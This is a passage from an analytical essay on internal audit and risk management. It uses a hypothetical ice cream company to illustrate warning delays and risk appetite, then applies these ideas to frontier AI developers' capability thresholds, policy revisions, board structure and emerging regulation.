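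Staff may keep early warnings to themselves. Luttenton and colleagues observe that when speaking up feels unsafe, difficult conversations happen only after it is too late to act. Early warnings are particularly easy to punish because the evidence for them is thin and many turn out to be wrong. An auditor can check for this by finding someone who raised a false alarm and asking what happened next. If a manager still jokes about it in meetings, other people have probably learned to wait until they are sure before speaking up.

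Companies have to ignore most of what they notice. Walker's options are to put a possible risk on the main list, monitor it, or ignore it for the time being. A decision to ignore a risk for now needs a date or condition for reconsidering it. When managers recorded why they had rejected the flood risk, they should also have recorded what would make them reconsider, such as building work across the river. Auditors should read the rejected items together as well as one at a time. If three shops on the same delivery route complain of soft ice cream, the truck's refrigeration is a more likely cause than a bad freezer in each shop, but this may be missed if a different person dismisses each complaint.

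When managers dismiss a warning that later proves right, auditors should judge the dismissal by what the managers knew or could easily have found out at the time, because managers can be wrong without having been careless.

### Timing one warning from start to finish

Suppose the auditors pick a risk that reached the register and trace how it got there. The company now buys its chocolate chips from a factory that also handles peanuts, and traces of peanut can kill an allergic customer. The auditors find these dates in the emails, production records and minutes.

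| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first signal |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | The supplier emails the purchasing clerk about the move | 0 |
| June 1 | The company starts using chips from the new factory | 55 |
| July 6 | The head of purchasing mentions the email at the quarterly review | 90 |
| July 9 | The quality manager adds a peanut warning to the labels | 93 |
| July 20 | The finance manager enters the risk in the register | 104 |
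| September 15 | The board reads about it | 161 |

The board learned of the risk more than five months after the company did. The most serious lapse, though, lasted 38 days, from June 1 to July 9, when the company made ice cream with the new chips and no warning on the label. The supplier had given it almost eight weeks' notice. If the clerk had forwarded the email to the quality manager in April, nobody would have been endangered, even if the register had stayed out of date until July.

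Of the 104 days before the risk entered the register, 90 passed before the quarterly review and 14 were spent writing the entry. A rule that any change of ingredient or factory goes to the quality manager the same day would remove nearly all of the 90-day wait, whereas a faster form would save two weeks at most.

Periodic reviews delay warnings even when everyone is on time. If managers review risks every three months, news that arrives on a random day waits about 45 days on average and about 90 at worst. If the board also meets every three months, on dates unrelated to the reviews, the news waits about another 45 days on average and 90 at worst. A warning can therefore take half a year to reach the board.

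Auditors should time several cases, because one is weak evidence. They also have to count the warnings that never reached the register. Only four of the ten items they followed forward earlier reached it. An average delay for those four would leave out the worst delays, which were for the two items that stopped with a department head.

### How often auditors should update their own assessment

Standard 9.4 requires the risk assessment behind the audit plan to be done at least once a year. It also requires the plan to be "dynamic", with timely updates as the business and its risks change. The IIA adds that the chief audit executive should follow news about risks continuously, and that a fast-changing organization may need to update its plan every six months, every quarter or even every month, but it doesn't require any of these shorter intervals. An outside assessor could object to a plan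 that had not been updated for a year while the business changed, but could not cite a fixed interval that the organization had missed.

Auditors' views of risk can change a great deal in a year. Accounting Today's *Governance in a risk era defined by geopolitical uncertainty* reports that the share of North American auditors who ranked geopolitical uncertainty among their organization's top five risks rose from 26 to 45 percent between two yearly surveys. A plan based on the earlier assessment would have reflected opinions that many auditors no longer held.

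Walker describes a company whose risk and audit group spent two months on a yearly assessment and then did not revisit it for the other ten. The head of the group changed this by having staff talk to the business units more often. The group kept a 12-month plan but now commits to only two quarters of it at a time. This seems a good compromise, because it leaves room for new risks without leaving every month's work open to change.

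The IIA advises reserving a percentage of the hours in an audit plan for unexpected work, so that there is time to make changes, and listing the engagements that would come next if more resources were available. It also advises auditors, managers and the board to agree in advance on which changes are large enough to require a revision of the plan. If a new risk requires a revision before the board can meet, the board should be told immediately and should formally approve the revision as soon as possible.

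For the ice cream company, which buys perhaps forty days of audit work a year, the reserve might be four days. In April the auditors could have used two of them to check what happens to letters from suppliers. Without a reserve, they would have had to cancel work the board had already approved, and a small audit firm may hesitate to propose that on the basis of one email.

### Audit frequency at frontier AI developers

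Gomez and colleagues distinguish how often auditors revise their plan from how often they audit each area in it. Both matter at a company whose risks change within months. They cite two reports by the AI developer Anthropic on cyberattacks that used its models. In August 2025, Anthropic described humans as still closely directing the operations. In November, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. An audit plan approved in September would have been based on the August account.

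For auditing each area, they compare four approaches. The costs they describe are mostly in staff time, skills and disruption.

| Approach | Benefit | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | A predictable baseline that staff can sustain | Findings may go out of date months before the next audit | Governance and stable systems |
| Every three or six months | More current findings | Repeated interviews, document requests and follow-up for safety and engineering staff | The highest-risk areas, especially after an incident |
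| Ad hoc | A limited opinion on a new problem within six to eight weeks | Planned audits slip, and the audited team may already be handling an incident | Serious surprises |
| Continuous, by automated checks | Problems surface almost at once, with few requests to staff | Equipment, upkeep, scarce skills and large amounts of sensitive data to protect | Access controls, logs and similar systems |

With major releases roughly 110 days apart, a developer would put out about three between annual audits. Even an ad hoc review would take up 40 to 50 percent of the time between two releases. It would therefore be better to schedule audits of a model's dangerous abilities around releases and test results than by the calendar. Gomez and colleagues partly do this by listing safety incidents, unexpected gains in capability and crossed test thresholds as reasons for more frequent audits.

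Auditing everything more often is also a poor solution, because the people who would answer the auditors' questions are largely those who run the safety tests, and interviews would take them away from that work. Gomez and colleagues recommend yearly audits of governance, frequent audits where risks change fastest, and automated checks on systems. This mix is sensible for testing controls.

Continuous auditing is weaker at detecting new risks than it looks, because software can check only what somebody has already decided to record. Gomez and colleagues credit it with detecting emerging risks in near real time. It would catch a known indicator that starts to rise, as the insurer's dashboard did, but a new kind of danger has no indicator yet. The software also needs to be audited, and the people auditing it may want to use software too.

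### The gap between auditors' worries and their work

Surveys show that auditors often spend their time on risks other than the ones that worry them most. The best recent evidence comes from Risk in Focus, a yearly survey by internal audit institutes. For the Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27*, an interim report on Europe and the United Kingdom, 797 chief audit executives and senior auditors assessed 16 areas of risk. The table below shows some of the ranks. In the last column, 1 means that organizations manage the risk most maturely.

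| Area | Rank as a risk | Rank by audit effort | Rank by maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Digital disruption, including AI | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Economic and geopolitical uncertainty | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Financial risk | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Fraud | 13 | 6 | 11 |
| Governance | 14 | 4 | 4 |

Two of the three risks that auditors rank highest are therefore the two that organizations manage least maturely, and neither is among the top seven for audit effort. *Risk in Focus 2026* (2025), a briefing from IFACI, the French institute of internal auditors, reports that digital disruption ranked third as a risk and eighth in audit effort in the previous European edition. It has since risen to second as a risk and stayed eighth in effort. The previous edition surveyed 879 chief audit executives, according to the Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026*, and a one-place change between two different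 samples means little.

The pattern extends beyond Europe. The IIA's *Risk in Focus Identifies the World's 5 Highest Risks*, which draws on more than 3,000 responses, reports that the fastest-changing risks have some of the weakest governance and lowest audit coverage. However, the IIA's *North America* summary, based on more than 200 responses, finds that digital disruption's share of auditors' attention has more than doubled in four years. In Europe, digital disruption also ranks first among the areas where auditors are increasing coverage.

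The effort ranks come from a survey in which auditors name the five areas that take most of their time, as the IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026* explains. The survey does not collect hours, so an auditor who spends a tenth of the year on geopolitical risk could leave it out of the top five, just as one who spends no time on it would. Auditors also have good reasons to spend time on lower-ranked risks. Fraud may rank 13th partly because they keep checking for it, and laws or regulators may require some of the work on governance.

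The Chartered IIA acknowledges that its data do not explain the mismatch, but suggests that audits of supply chains and resilience already cover some geopolitical risk. This is plausible, since auditors can check whether a company has a second supplier even though they cannot audit a trade war. The explanation is less convincing for AI, because a company's AI systems have owners, budgets and records that auditors can examine.

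Auditors seem more comfortable with the mismatch than their own rankings justify. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence that coverage was proportionate to each risk ranged from 4.04 to 5.37. The Chartered IIA interprets this as auditors being highly satisfied, but 4 is the middle of the scale, so the averages for the lowest-scoring areas, which include AI and geopolitics, are close to neutral. The institute's best suggestion is that auditors set explicit criteria for when a risk "moves tier" and agree on how to reallocate staff when it does. This would put the IIA's advice on revising the plan into practice.

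Like a risk register, the survey also misses risks that nobody listed beforehand, because respondents can only choose from 16 set areas. One of these, "Digital disruption (including AI)", covers both a late software project and a model that could help someone make a weapon, so an auditor who spends a month on the software project can truthfully report time spent on AI.

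## Checking that the risks taken match the board's risk appetite

Once managers have identified a risk and reported it to their superiors, someone has to decide whether the company can accept it. At the ice cream company, managers can make that decision consistently only if the board has told them how much risk it will accept. Auditors then check whether the risks the company takes stay within that amount.

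### From a board's statement to a trigger

Under Principle 7 of COSO's 2017 framework, an organization "defines risk appetite in the context of creating, preserving, and realizing value". In a passage that Luttenton and colleagues quote from the full framework, COSO adds that appetite sets a range of appropriate practices "rather than specifying a limit". This leaves managers room for judgment but makes appetite hard to audit, because auditors have no specified limit to compare the risks against.

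COSO's 2020 paper *Risk Appetite*, by the consultant Frank Martens and the accounting professor Larry Rittenberg, links appetite to strategy and to the risk an organization "is willing and needs to take". For example, an ice cream company that refused every risk would never launch a new flavor. If a strategy carries more risk than the appetite allows, COSO says the organization can revise the strategy, choose another or revisit the appetite, according to Radical Compliance's *New COSO Risk Appetite Guidance* (2020). Revisiting the appetite usually takes the least work, so auditors should examine that choice most closely.

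A board's risk appetite statement has to be developed further before anyone can act on it. GARP, an association of risk professionals, recommends writing a short statement for each major risk, then choosing a measure to track it, then setting thresholds for that measure. It prefers forward-looking measures but acknowledges that many organizations have only backward-looking ones. Luttenton and colleagues add that crossing a threshold must lead to action. In their example, a bank expanding into riskier loans sets an acceptable level of losses relative to its return. If early missed payments exceed the acceptable range, the bank lends less and tightens its checks on borrowers.

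For the ice cream company's cold store, the chain might look like this.

| Step | Who decides | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | The board | Short interruptions to cooling are acceptable. The chance of losing most of the stock must be no more than 1 in 100 a year. |
| Risk tolerance | The board, on managers' advice | For the objective of keeping stock frozen, up to 20 hours without cooling in a year |
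| Limit | Managers | No single interruption longer than 8 hours |
| Trigger | Managers | After 4 hours, the operations manager books space in another firm's cold store and calls the managing director |

Without cooling, the stock stays frozen for about 12 hours if the doors are shut, so a limit of 8 hours leaves time to move it. The board cares about melted stock, but the chance of losing stock can't be measured directly. The cold store's log records every hour without cooling, so those hours serve as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the risk.

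Luttenton and colleagues suggest that managers treat thresholds as working hypotheses, trying them for one cycle and then adjusting them. This is good advice for the 4-hour trigger, because managers will see after a few interruptions whether it leaves enough time. It does not work for the 1-in-100 limit, because one cycle without a loss is almost no evidence of how likely such a rare loss is.

### Auditing the chain

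Auditors start by checking that a risk appetite statement exists and that the board approved it. A paragraph the finance manager wrote for the bank is only the finance manager's opinion if the board never saw it. The board's minutes should show that directors discussed what the statement would allow and rule out.

The auditors then check whether managers could apply the risk appetite statement. Two managers could both follow "We have a low appetite for food safety risk" and do opposite things. To test this, the auditors can describe the same case to each manager separately, such as a batch with a borderline test result, and ask whether to sell it. If the answers differ, the statement is too vague to serve as a criterion, and the auditors should report that first. Luttenton and colleagues have a similar test, which is whether a leader can apply the boundary to a real decision in under 60 seconds.

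The auditors next check the cold store's log, which shows interruptions of one, two, three and six hours over the past year. The total of 12 hours is within the tolerance, and the longest interruption is within the limit. But the operations manager should have booked space elsewhere four hours into the six-hour interruption, and there is no record of a booking or a call. The stock was fine, as she may point out, but after four hours she couldn't have known that the cooling would return two hours later. The auditors report that the trigger was breached and that the board never heard about it.

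Some companies use red, yellow and green ratings to show where they stand against their risk appetite. A chief risk officer whom Luttenton and colleagues interviewed tied each color to a measured threshold and agreed in advance with the board on what would happen when the color changed. An auditor can recalculate such ratings from the underlying data, but not ratings that managers choose by discussion.

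The hardest check is whether residual risk falls within the appetite. Suppose long power cuts have hit the site twice in twenty years, or about once every ten years, and the generator fails to start in about one test out of ten. The chance of losing most of the stock this way is then roughly 1 in 100 a year, which is the board's limit.

That calculation covers only the risks in the register, which omits compressor failure. The compressor has failed twice in twenty years, and the technician repaired it within hours each time. After she retires, a failure would probably last more than 12 hours, which adds 10 in 100 and brings the total to about 11 in 100. Two failures are weak evidence for a rate, but even if the true rate were a fifth as high, the total would be three times the board's limit.

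If the register had no entry for the technician, the company would appear to be within its risk appetite. It would actually be taking eleven times the risk its board allowed, without anyone having decided to do so. Comparing the register with the board's appetite is therefore worth little until auditors have tested the register for omissions.

Risks that are each acceptable alone can also exceed the board's appetite when combined. If a fire, a poisoned batch and the loss of the summer's stock each have a 1-in-100 chance of ruining the company in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 3 in 100. A board that approved a separate limit for each risk may never have considered the combined risk.

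### When managers accept too much risk

Suppose that in February the operations manager decides not to have the technician train a successor, because training would cost $15,000 and the compressor has worked well for years. The manager has now accepted the risk, so Standard 11.5 applies.

The standard applies when the chief audit executive, here the head of the outside audit firm, concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organization's risk appetite or tolerance allows. The IIA advises the chief audit executive to first explain the concern to the manager responsible, hear the manager's reasons and try to agree on a new plan. If they can't agree, the chief audit executive must discuss the matter with senior management, which at this company means the managing director. If the chief audit executive determines that senior management has not resolved it, they must take it to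 the board, which decides what to do.

The auditors' job is to make sure that the people entitled to accept the risk know about it. The chief audit executive does not resolve the risk, because hiring a mechanic or ordering the training would be a management decision, and the auditors would later have to audit their own choice.

The IIA recommends recording the risk, the reason for concern, management's reason for not acting, the date, and the name of the person who accepted the risk. The name is probably the most useful item, because managers may look harder at a risk if their own names are attached to it. Managers can also accept a risk by doing nothing. For example, if training due by February hasn't happened and management hasn't explained why, the chief audit executive may treat the lack of progress as acceptance.

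Standard 11.5 does not help with a risk that nobody has noticed, since management cannot knowingly accept it. The auditors first have to report the omission as a finding, and they escalate only if managers then leave the risk too high. The standard is harder to apply where the board has never stated an appetite. The chief audit executive then has to infer one from discussions with directors and managers, and an operations manager can easily dispute that inference. Auditors would do better to ask the board to state its appetite before they need to apply the standard.

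If the board hears all this and accepts a chance of 11 in 100, the auditors have done what the standard requires. That is reasonable when the company itself would bear most of the loss. The IIA lists harm to "employees or other stakeholders" among the possible effects of exceeding a risk appetite, but auditors still compare the risks taken with the organization's own appetite.

### Capability thresholds at AI developers

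Frontier AI developers rarely express their appetite for catastrophic risk as a probability. They mainly use capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast these with risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They note that companies sometimes call a risk threshold for business risks their "risk appetite". In the cold store example, the 1-in-100 limit is a risk threshold. A capability threshold resembles the 8-hour limit because both are proxies that are easier to measure than the risk itself.

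Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Other thresholds cover models that could sabotage the organizations relying on them and models that could automate research in important fields, including AI itself.

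OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two capability levels, High for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and Critical for models that could create unprecedented ones.

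The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". They cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has signatories define their own tiers of risk in terms of capabilities instead of setting a common threshold. Signatories may add estimates of risk to the tiers, and they explain why the tiers are suitable and leave a safety margin. They go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

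| Text | What the limit measures | Effect of reaching it | Maximum probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ice cream board's appetite | Chance of losing most of the stock | Managers reduce the risk or go to the board | 1 in 100 a year |
| Anthropic | What a model could help people do, or do itself | Planned safeguards, with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry | None |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability in three areas | Safeguards, which depend on the area and level | None |
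| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | A safeguard plan and a review of whether it is adequate | None |
| EU Code | Tiers that each developer defines | The developer proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable | Optional |

A usable appetite statement needs both the size of a harm and its acceptable likelihood. The developers describe the size of the harm they are trying to prevent, in some cases quite precisely, but don't state how likely they would allow that harm to be. The ice cream company would have the same problem if it set an 8-hour limit without deciding what chance of losing the stock was acceptable. Managers could comply with the limit every day, but nobody could tell whether it was too strict or too loose.

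### What an auditor could test

An auditor could test much of this. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far below the capability thresholds, or if the model had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. For each release, an auditor could check when the capability tests were run, who decided that the model was below the threshold, and whether any required safeguards were running on the day of release.

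Anthropic has done some of this checking itself. In October 2024, it reported in its log of policy changes that it had several times failed to follow the policy to the letter during the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Testers had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy described. Anthropic judged that these failures all posed minimal risk.

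The late tests are the easiest failure to audit and probably the least important. An auditor can find a three-day delay by comparing two dates, but needs people who could have done the testing themselves to judge whether the testers drew out a model's full ability. Tests that don't draw out that ability make the model look safer than it is.

Some thresholds also depend heavily on judgment. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. An auditor could check the cost comparison and the measured pace, but nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold,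 but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. An auditor could turn this into a rule that a company acts as though a model has crossed a threshold whenever it cannot confidently rule that out.

OpenAI faced the same difficulty in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The tests had taken place over the previous few days, and OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. The news came out much faster than at the ice cream company, where the board did not hear about the peanuts for more than five months.

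A risk appetite requires prompt reporting, but managers also need to know what to do when they reach a limit. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 text, OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. An auditor in August would have asked which safeguards the company now required, who had chosen them, and whether that person was also responsible for the release date.

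An auditor could not establish from these documents that the thresholds keep the risk to the public acceptably low. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and less often how likely that was. They argued that this could make thresholds too strict, because other obstacles may stop an attacker. But it could also make them too loose, if several weaker capabilities together make an attack likely before a model reaches any single threshold.

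### When a company revises its thresholds

Strategic Finance's *COSO issues new risk appetite guidance* quotes Paul Sobel, COSO's chairman at the time, who said in 2020 that an organization may need to adjust its risk appetite, or even its strategy, when the business environment shifts. Auditors need to examine the reason for such a change. An earlier COSO paper mentions a chief executive who reported that his organization needed a larger risk appetite because its profits were likely to fall or stagnate. That may be a sound business decision, but a company under pressure can also raise a limit it has breached so that the breach no longer counts.

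Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards has to stop. After the three-day delay, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That explanation is plausible, and an auditor could check it by comparing the quality of tests before and after the change. But the longer interval also makes another missed deadline less likely, even if the company gets no better at finishing tests on time.

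The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It still makes some firm commitments, such as not weakening its present protections against weapons misuse.

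The argument has some merit, because the risk to the public depends on what all developers do. But every developer can make it at once, and an auditor can't test what rivals would have done during a pause that never happened. Anthropic also has commitments that take effect when it is confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. Those are easier to audit if the company decides in advance what evidence would make it confident.

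*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It adds that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. An internal auditor would probably agree about honesty, because a rule that managers ignore gives the board false assurance, and directors can at least decide what to do about a gap that managers admit. The public is still less protected than it would have been if Anthropic had kept its old commitment.

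A company can also stop tracking a risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. It planned to handle persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds the reasoning unpersuasive and points to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. An auditor could test the restriction on campaigning. But an appetite statement is meant to set limits, and the framework no longer has a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI has to add safeguards.

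When a threshold changes, auditors should find out who approved it, what reason they recorded, and whether any model was close to the old threshold at the time. They should also apply the old rule to the latest model and tell the board what that rule would have required. If the ice cream company's board raised its limit from 1 in 100 to 11 in 100 a week after the auditors' report, the new risk appetite statement would be valid, but the directors should have to see the old and new limits side by side.

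### The case for stating a probability

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers write down a risk threshold first and use it to set their capability thresholds. A company would decide, for example, the most a model may add to the chance of a successful biological attack. It would then map how the model could contribute to such an attack and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where it estimates the added risk would exceed the limit. The company would rely mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions. The ice cream company did the same when it derived its 8-hour limit from the chance of losing its stock.

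Other industries have such numbers. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries with two such thresholds require companies to reduce any risk between them until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

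Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold addresses the harm people care about, while a capability threshold may concern an ability that turns out to be harmless. A risk threshold lets a company compare the danger of cyberattacks with that of weapons on one scale and use the comparison to divide its safety budget. It also commits the company to a limit before the results arrive, when managers have less reason to talk themselves into accepting the results. The company can still choose which safeguards to use, which helps while the technology is changing quickly.

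They object to their own proposal mainly because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A fixed limit also gives people an incentive to produce low estimates, much as executives negotiate their risk scores down. And people disagree about how to weigh harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards, which setting a limit requires. For these reasons, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and to carry more weight as estimates improve.

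Developers and regulators have since followed the second half of this advice more than the first. Companies still define the thresholds in their frameworks as capabilities, and the EU Code makes risk estimates optional. Anthropic comes closest to a reply in its 2026 policy, where it argues that nobody can yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, so a developer should instead make a strong argument that its models are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that different parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

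Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which it says quantify risk across all its deployed models, and which state whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. These reports are more informative than a capability threshold alone. But if a company sets no limit beforehand, it can decide what is acceptable after seeing the estimate, which Koessler and colleagues wanted to prevent. Even a rough limit would help an auditor. If a board had written "no more than 1 in 10,000 per model" and the estimate was "somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100", the auditor could report that the company had not shown it was within its appetite, a finding that the estimate alone would not support.

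### Who should set the appetite for harm to the public

The best argument for letting companies set their own risk appetite for now is that they accept some risk on other people's behalf whenever they release a model, whether or not they write down how much. They also know the most about their models and can revise a threshold in weeks, while a law may take years. GovAI reports that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that these gave lawmakers a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU.

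The case against judging risks by the board's appetite is stronger for catastrophic risks, because most of the people who could be harmed are outside the company and have no vote on its board. COSO refers to the risk an organization "needs to take," which makes sense when a company may lose its own money. But a developer's need to keep up with rivals gives other people no reason to accept a higher chance of an epidemic.

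The risks that separate companies accept also add up. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If that means 0.01 percentage points per release, and 12 companies each made three such releases a year, the total increase could approach 0.36 percentage points a year. Internal auditors would find no breach at any company, because each would have stayed within its own risk appetite.

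Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define these thresholds. Anthropic similarly thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties governed all relevant developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate. It would be sensible for companies to publish their own figures now and for regulators to set a maximum later, with companies free to choose lower figures. Internal auditors would then have a criterion that managers and directors could not loosen.

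Until then, auditors judge the risks taken against whatever risk appetite the board has approved. If the directors of an AI developer knowingly accepted a 1-in-100 chance of causing an epidemic, the chief audit executive could object strongly, but Standard 11.5 gives no step for escalating the matter beyond the board.

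## Whether frontier AI developers have, or must have, internal audit

A chief audit executive can object to a developer's risk appetite only if the developer has appointed one. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should set up such a function. In a 2024 revision, he still found no public sign that any of them had, though he acknowledged that they might have done so without disclosing it. That finding is now out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited internal auditors, but mostly for work on finance, security and compliance.

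### What the developers have set up

OpenAI has advertised for three people to lead parts of an internal audit function that it wants to build "from the ground up". The *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, the post closest to safety, will audit cybersecurity, cloud systems and software, along with AI risks that include model governance, human oversight and "responsible AI". The *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* will cover legal compliance and the risks of new products and partnerships, and the *Finance & Operations Audit Leader* will cover accounting and suspected fraud.

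"Model governance" could include how OpenAI decides which dangers to test its models for, so the technology auditor could reasonably propose an engagement on risk identification. But none of the three ads mentions catastrophic risk or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a team with this remit could work for years without examining either.

The auditors will report to executives, regulators and the board. OpenAI lists all three posts under Finance and does not identify in the ads who manages the head of the function. If the head reports to the finance chief, there is a conflict of interest, because finance chiefs care when a model goes on sale. It is less direct than in an audit of the treasury, because finance chiefs do not run safety tests.

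Anthropic has a head of internal audit, to whom the jobs advertised in its *Head of IT SOX* and *Head of Business Controls* postings both report. The second posting survives as a copy on a job board. Both jobs are about complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on financial reporting, and both include reporting to the board and its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and the auditors. Neither job includes any duty under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Other members of the team may have such duties, but the hiring suggests that Anthropic expanded internal audit because of a stock market listing rather than worry about dangerous models.

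Anthropic also wants both people to design and implement controls as well as test them. Companies often give internal auditors this work before a listing, when few other employees know how to do it. But the work weakens the auditors' independence, so somebody else should test the controls they design.

None of these ads mentions the IIA's standards. If either company has adopted them, its board should receive either an audit of catastrophic risk or an explanation of why there is none, because a developer that publishes warnings about weapons and loss of control could hardly deny that both are high-risk areas.

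Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta are older and much larger than the startups, and their boards' audit committees have overseen internal audit functions for years. Schuett's finding was therefore always less true of Google DeepMind than of the startups. But companies rarely publish internal audit reports, so outsiders can't tell whether Alphabet's auditors have ever examined how Google DeepMind chooses its tests for dangerous capabilities.

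### Who sits on Anthropic's board

An internal auditor's independence depends on the independence of the board that receives the findings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 in preparation for selling shares to the public, describes an unusual board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Through a separate class of stock, the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

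This gives Anthropic's auditors a better audience than auditors have at most founder-controlled companies. But the chief executive sits on the board, and the president chairs it. Auditors with bad news about either executive's decisions would do better to start with the audit committee, because US rules for listed companies allow only independent directors on it.

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". An auditor could use that purpose as a criterion when assessing harm to outsiders, though it is as broad as most missions.

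### What stock exchanges, the EU and American states require

The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function that assesses its risk management processes and internal controls. The company may use an outside firm for this. The requirement is closer to the IIA's former Standard 2120 than to anything in the current edition. Nasdaq has no such rule. It proposed one in 2013 and withdrew it after companies complained about the cost.

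Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are listed on Nasdaq, and Anthropic has applied to list there. The founders' votes make Anthropic a "controlled company", which Nasdaq exempts from some requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors, but not from its audit committee requirements. OpenAI has no listed shares, so no exchange's listing rules apply to it.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an audit of risk identification. It commits signatories to identifying systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They must always consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and they must also look for other systemic risks through a structured process. This combination is sensible because the list keeps companies from overlooking the obvious risks and the search gives them some chance of finding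 the rest.

Gomez and colleagues explain that Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how they identify, prioritize, mitigate and monitor systemic risks. The results of these assessments go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code mentions a chief audit executive as one person who could hold this responsibility, but companies may organize the work differently and do not have to follow the IIA's standards. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

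California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must describe how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow the framework. The law itself defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer therefore can't leave out those kinds of incident on the grounds that they would cost it little. But the law doesn't require anyone independent to check how well the developer searches for them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

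Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028. The audits' value for risk identification will depend on their criteria. Auditors who compare a company's conduct with its own published framework can find that it skipped a promised test, but they would have no finding to report about a risk the framework never mentioned.

| Source of the duty | Is internal audit required? | Does it reach risk identification? |
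|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange | Yes | Yes, as part of risk management in general |
| Nasdaq | No | No |
| EU Code | No, but somebody must give the board assurance | Yes, expressly |
| California SB 53 | No | Developers describe their approach, without an independent check |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, but outside audits start in 2028 | Only if auditors look beyond the published framework |

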